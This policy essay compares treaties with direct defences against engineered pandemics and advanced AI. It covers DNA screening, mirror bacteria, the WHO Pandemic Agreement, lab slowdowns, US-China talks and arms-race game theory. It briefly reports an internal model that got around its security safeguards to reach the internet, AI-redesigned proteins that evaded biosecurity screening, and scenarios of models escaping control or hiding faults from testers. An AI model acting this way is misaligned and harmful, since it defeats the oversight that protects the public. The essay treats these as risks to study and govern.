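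Screening software also goes out of date. In October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that AI could redesign some protein sequences so that the software missed them. Screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which argues that such repairs need permanent funding.

### Restraint on mirror life

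Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some biologists hoped to, partly because mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards a mirror cell, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by their molecular shapes, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might miss it too. The bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed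 it was safe, and that funders refuse to support such work.

Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The main disagreement has been over where restraint should begin. Mirror-image proteins are useful and harmless by themselves, but a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would be a valuable research tool and a large step towards a living mirror cell.

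Mirror bacteria are a favourable case for coordination. Only a few laboratories could attempt to make them, no company or army depends on the work, and a country that succeeded would endanger itself. Relying on defences would also work poorly, since respirators can't protect crops or wild animals. But restraint among scientists is weaker than a law, and it may not last once the work becomes cheap.

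### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The committee vote the day before was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The agreement (WHO, 2025) requires each party to strengthen disease surveillance and have national plans covering subjects including infections that spread from animals and the safety and security of laboratories. Most of these duties have qualifiers such as "subject to the availability of resources", and the guidelines that members later adopt on prevention and surveillance won't be binding.

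The most specific promise is that, in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. Under Article 12 of the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), it would donate at least 10% of its production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. In exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

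The agreement has no rule on DNA synthesis, no laboratory inspections and no penalties. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* notes that it gives WHO no authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. The agreement would therefore do little to stop somebody making a pathogen. It would mainly make the response faster and fairer, which could still save many lives in a pandemic that fell well short of causing extinction.

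The agreement isn't in force either. Countries can't sign it until governments adopt an annex setting out the terms of the sharing system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries pressed for binding contracts with drug companies in September 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group, reports that negotiators were also still divided over which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

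A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and its Brazilian co-chair said it had made significant progress. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Governments hope to adopt the annex in May 2027. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). If those took two years, it would enter into force in 2029, almost eight years after governments decided to negotiate. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025 and left WHO a year later.

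### Defences that need no agreement

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project, looks for new viruses by sequencing wastewater. In 2024 the project's Jeff Kaufman estimated that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before it had infected 0.2% of the people in the monitored areas. His estimate assumes that people would shed the virus as they shed the one that causes COVID-19. Sampling the air in airports and clinics could detect respiratory viruses that rarely reach sewage, although air samples contain far less genetic material.

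The warning may be short. If infections double every four days, a virus that has infected 0.2% of a population will reach 20% in about 27 days. Detecting a virus this fast therefore helps most if protection is already in place. Detection leaves much more time to respond to a slow virus that spreads for months before causing symptoms.

Vaccines are unlikely to arrive within 27 days. Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to shorten this to 100 days. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021. But COVID-19 was caused by a natural virus that killed a small proportion of those it infected, so we can infer little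 from this estimate about a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines.

Respirators filter out particles, so they work regardless of the pathogen's genes. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator reduces the particles its wearer inhales by 90%, and a full-face one by 98%. At roughly $30 each, reusable half-masks for 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, not including storage, spare filters and training. A government that bought them would protect its food, water and power supplies even if no other country did the same.

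Germicidal light could protect people who aren't wearing respirators. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, kills microbes in the air of occupied rooms. It cut airborne bacteria by 98% in a British test chamber and an airborne virus by 99.8% in an American room where staff cleaned mouse cages. Evidence that cleaner air prevents disease is much weaker. A randomised trial of an older type of ultraviolet device in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Residents also catch infections in places without lamps. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, which is harmful indoors.

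All these defences protect a country that adopts them, whatever its neighbours do, but its government still has to pay for them. In August 2025, the United States cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest type to design.

### The comparison in numbers

An agreement that covers only pandemics reduces no other risk, so the risk share s cancels out of the break-even formula. Let y be the proportion by which working rules would cut the risk from engineered pandemics. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, with t the share of the risk still ahead when the rules take effect. Direct work does better when:

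d × (1 − g) > p × y × t

The values below are assumptions. The rules are compulsory screening in every country with DNA suppliers, plus a ban on creating mirror life. The middle value of p is higher than the 9% calculated earlier for a weapons treaty because screening is cheap and American buyers can help spread it. The defences are sequencing, respirators, germicidal light and vaccine preparation in several large countries. The table uses t = 0.93 throughout, which corresponds to a seven-year delay.

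| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that states agree and the rules work (p) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Cut in pandemic risk if the rules work (y) | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| **Expected cut from rules** | 0.2% | 2.8% | 18.6% |
| Chance that governments build and maintain the defences | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Cut in pandemic risk if they do | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of the benefit given back (g) | 20% | 10% | 0% |
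| **Expected cut from defences** | 0.5% | 5.4% | 24% |

Defences do better in every column, but the ranges overlap almost completely. The five assumptions that vary can combine in 243 ways, and defences do better in 150 of them (62%). The result depends most on how well the defences work once they exist. Defences do better in 26% of combinations if they cut the risk by 2%, and in 91% if they cut it by 30%. Starting from the middle column, raising either p or y to its high value also makes the rules the better option, while changing g within its range makes no difference.

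The rules might also do harm. Sharing pathogen samples, as the Pandemic Agreement requires, would put dangerous material in more laboratories. But if a similar provision in the rules raised pandemic risk by 0.5%, their expected cut in the middle column would fall only from 2.8% to 2.7%.

Cost matters far more. Suppose the defences cost $20 billion over ten years and the rules cost governments and suppliers $1 billion. In the middle column, the rules would cut pandemic risk by 2.8% per billion dollars and the defences by 0.27%. If p and y were both at their low values, the rules would cut it by only 0.23% per billion, slightly less than the defences.

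### The case for each

Supporters of coordination can point out that an attacker may design a pathogen to get past defences, which is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected so little from their $250 billion health programme. Preventing a release also protects people in countries that could never afford respirators or germicidal lamps. Mirror bacteria might do so much damage to crops and ecosystems that the only dependable protection would be not to make them.

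The first argument for defences is that prevention can easily fail. A single supplier or laboratory may be enough to undermine it, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI is also making biology easier. In August 2026 researchers published a study of 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes, although these infect only bacteria. Defences also help against accidents and natural outbreaks, so governments have reasons to pay for them even if they doubt that anybody will engineer a pandemic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports DNA screening but calls it only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

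On the middle values, a government with $21 billion should pay for both screening and defences, with nearly all the money going to defences. This would cut the risk by about 8%. A foundation with $10 million should probably begin with screening, by supporting legislation, software upkeep and tests of whether suppliers comply. It could also fund trials of germicidal light, because better evidence on how well defences work would do the most to settle the comparison. Funding better diplomatic relations in general looks less promising here, since the most useful rules are narrow and one large market can do much to spread them.

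## Working it through: advanced AI

Most disagreement about engineered pandemics is about how effective known remedies would be. With advanced AI, people also disagree about how large the danger is, when it will arrive, whether safety research can succeed in time and who would have to join an agreement.

Surveys of AI researchers put the risk at 5% to 10%, while the AI Futures Project puts it at 75% for a full-speed takeoff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that this would probably cause extinction. As with pandemics, the size of the risk cancels out when comparing two ways of reducing it, but it still matters when choosing between AI and another risk.

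Forecasts of timing vary almost as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since become earlier. Many people, including the Metaculus forecasters cited earlier, now expect such systems within a decade, and a few think they already exist.

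Who has to join depends on how far behind the other developers are. If Chinese companies are years behind, a rule for American companies could work alone for a while. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". But a lead in chips doesn't protect a model from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while stopping the best-equipped state attackers takes level 5.

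### What companies and governments have agreed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing the development of advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk were among those who agreed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

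On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House accord. They accepted four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

The two companies that have since gone furthest acted separately. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also announced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each new threshold.

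China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would take it forward at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The dialogue's aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and opening a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

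In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. Bessent announced the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

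The table separates commitments on safety checks from commitments on speed.

| Step | Safety checks | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads' statements, September | None specified | A slower pace in principle | Statements of intent |
| White House accord, September | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Voluntary, no penalties |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Time to improve security | Halted training and evaluation of most of its capable models | One company |
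| Trump–Xi understanding, November | Human involvement in major military operations | None | Unwritten |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Time to improve safeguards | At least six weeks | One company |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | None | 14 days | One company, experimental |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | Safeguards before each threshold | Limits on capability | Proposal only |

Only individual companies have made specific commitments on speed, and these cover short periods. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 72% if all three labs in the model waited six weeks before the takeoff while computing power kept growing, and to about 74% if only one lab waited. Anthropic's delay may reduce the risk by less than this because the company hasn't stopped its smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*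 (2026). It may also reduce the risk by more, since Anthropic is moving dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. Amodei wants a federal law because he thinks voluntary measures aren't enough. The companies are reporting the same incentives that the race models describe. But OpenAI and Amodei's company would help shape the rules, so they have a stake in the regulation they support.

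A safety check limits how fast AI is developed if failing it can stop a project. Under Amodei's proposed law, a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project's example goes further: independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it. That lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%, which Gan's model treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The figures are judgements, but they show how much the risk depends on whether an auditor can block a project.

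Companies have also done little to prepare for a failure that affects several of them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that their policies focus on prevention and leave companies to improvise a joint response. It proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in advance for specific emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. A public authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. The registry would not need a treaty, and one country could start it within months.

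### What safety research has shown

In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures in AI systems. This is encouraging because AI could greatly increase the amount of safety research. But people had already identified those ten failures, so the result is weak evidence that automated researchers could handle failures nobody has noticed, or a system that hides its faults from its testers.

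The same limit appears in other automated research. In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, some at least ten times better than published designs. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again without human help. AI can make rapid progress when a computer can score each attempt reliably, but nobody has a reliable way to score whether a system more capable than its testers will remain safe.

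Results on present systems may not carry over to more capable ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts expect most current alignment techniques to work only within a limited range of capabilities. Researchers who design controls for untrusted AI systems mostly accept that their own methods have the same limit. Containment has already failed at least once. OpenAI paused in September after an internal model got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

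Better tests of when an AI system becomes dangerous could help governments agree on a limit, as well as helping a company decide when to stop. Mengesha cites experiments in which people contributed money to avoid crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments negotiating over AI face the same uncertainty about where the danger begins.

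### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to get there before others. They begin with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then lower two of them. The table shows one country's payoff before and after the change.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

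They lower the payoff when both race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A misaligned system could seize power, somebody could misuse an aligned one, a country could start a war to stop its rival from winning, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over control to machines. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. The others depend partly on laws and institutions, which adapt slowly.

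A race also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if the company won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before more capable ones replace them.

The winner of a race to build advanced AI may not gain control over everyone else, which reduces the benefit of racing alone. A small lead may not be decisive, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

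Rendall and colleagues stress the danger of war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win. AI might also help one country find another's submarines and mobile launchers, which would threaten the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But a government that merely fears losing its weapons might use them early in a crisis.

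Under the revised payoffs, racing no longer gains anything if the rival holds back, but it still yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore do better to race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because racing persuades a rival that it must race too. Let a be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and b the chance if the country races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − a) on average and racing is worth 3 − 2b, so holding back is better when:

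b > 1.5 × a

If a country that holds back faces a 20% chance that its rival will race, restraint is the better choice only if racing would raise that chance above 30%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact payoffs, so this ratio of 1.5 is only an illustration. They also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

Evidence about China therefore matters a lot. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a is low and an American race could create the competitor it is meant to beat. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But public statements like this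 are easy to make, and China could make them while running a secret programme.

### The case for a careful lead

A developer can want a lead without wanting to go as fast as possible. If it is a year ahead, it can spend part of that year on safety and still finish first, as the leader can in Gan's two-country model. If a developer without a lead paused, whoever didn't pause would have the most advanced systems.

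Supporters of this approach also think alignment research depends on access to the most capable models. Results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing everyone down slows safety research too. An early success could also speed up cures for diseases and economic growth.

Their other main argument is about who would win, since many of them fear that an authoritarian government with a decisive lead would make its rule permanent. Bessent gave a more immediate reason in November, calling a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

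A careful lead has to survive many tests. Barnett and Scher consider an American national project and list seven challenges:

- staying ahead of other countries
- keeping advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoiding war
- overcoming any technical limits on progress
- avoiding misaligned systems
- turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- preventing a seizure of power at home

If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of going well, all would go well only 48% of the time. This figure overstates the danger because some failures would be harmless, such as a project running into technical limits. Still, war, misalignment and a domestic seizure of power could each be catastrophic.

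The leader would also have to slow down at the right moment, when its systems were most valuable. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes wait a few weeks. The delay came 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, and nobody knows whether shareholders would accept a delay of a year. Rivals can see that a company or country is pulling ahead, but not whether it intends to be careful.

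The argument for having a lead therefore supports protecting an existing lead more than it supports moving faster. Stronger security keeps rivals from stealing a model and gives its owner more time to be careful, without speeding up the technology. Anthropic says it now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

### The comparison for four views

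The formula is the one used for pandemics, so direct work does better than an agreement on AI alone when:

d × (1 − g) > p × y × t

The symbols mean the same as before, except that y is now the cut in AI risk if the agreement works. The next table assumes that developers give back 30% of the safety gain (g), in line with Gan's model. The other inputs are assumptions for projects of equal cost.

| View | p | y | t | Agreement's expected cut | Break-even cut for research | Assumed cut from research |
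|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI within three years | 9% | 50% | 20% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Transformative AI in some decades | 9% | 50% | 100% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Alignment nearly solved | 20% | 30% | 67% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 1% |
| Alignment unsolvable in time | 5% | 80% | 67% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 0.3% |

If there are only three years to act, t is 20%, because only one of the five treaties considered earlier took effect that quickly, and research does better than coordination. The most useful research is work that companies can apply to their next models, such as containment, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities. For somebody who prefers coordination, the best options are steps that need few signatures, such as Mengesha's registry, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, or an American law.

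Such a law could come close to matching research. If it had a 15% chance of passing and working, had an 80% chance of arriving in time, and would then cut AI risk by a quarter, it would cut that risk by 3% in expectation. Research would have to cut AI risk by 4.3% to match it. Trump's opposition to rules that would "control or stifle" AI is a reason to lower the 15%. But funding for AI safety may more than triple in 2026. With logarithmic returns, research that would have achieved a 5% cut at 2025 funding would then achieve about 1.5%, and the law would be the better choice.

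If advanced AI is **decades away**, there is time for any of the five treaties, but research on today's systems may be obsolete before the danger arrives. The table's p stays at 9% because a longer wait gives negotiators more chances but also requires the agreement to last longer. A treaty written now would probably limit the wrong technology, so additional effort should go to work that will stay useful, such as developing methods of verifying limits on AI, maintaining regular contact between American and Chinese officials, and training researchers.

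**If alignment is nearly solved**, more alignment research can reduce the risk only a little. The remaining danger comes from developers who don't use the solution and from people who misuse AI that obeys them. Here p is higher because agreeing to adopt a known method is less demanding than agreeing to pause. Effort should go to making the method cheap, requiring every developer to use it, and agreeing on limits to military use.

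This view can also be a reason to switch from AI to another risk. Suppose four-fifths of Ord's 10 percentage points of AI risk come from loss of control, and alignment research removes nine-tenths of that part. AI risk would then fall to 2.8 points, less than the 3.3 points he gives to engineered pandemics.

If research can't make advanced AI safe before somebody builds it, the only protection is not to build it yet. Barnett and Scher, who hold this position, want governments to prepare an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide) and then use it. The halt might have to last for decades. They compare this plan with three alternatives.

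| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, and the first column largely follows from their belief that alignment is very hard. A halt would require more of governments than any other agreement considered here, so it gets only a 5% chance in the comparison. It still does far better than research that can't succeed. Technical experts who hold this view could work on chip monitoring or on demonstrations that would convince governments of the danger. General improvements in diplomatic relations would be too indirect.

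A halt also requires the most care in deciding who controls it. On Ord's estimate, a halt that worked would remove about 5.3 of AI's 10 percentage points of risk. It would do more harm than good if enforcing it created more than a 5.3% chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who puts AI risk at 50% could accept up to about a 27% chance.

A person can hold more than one of these views, because two concern timing and two concern difficulty. For somebody who expects transformative AI within three years and thinks alignment can't be solved by then, the expected cut in risk is 0.8% from a halt and 0.2% from research. The halt is the better choice, though its expected benefit is small. Short timelines therefore favour research only for people who think research can succeed quickly.

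For someone undecided among these views, the best next step is probably to work on verification and tests of dangerous capabilities. An agreement on the speed of AI development would need both, and tests also help companies working alone. Neither depends on the US and China signing anything this year. Funding general alignment research is the next priority if advanced AI seems close and the research seems tractable. Another voluntary safety statement would add little, since companies have already made several and none limits the speed of the whole industry.
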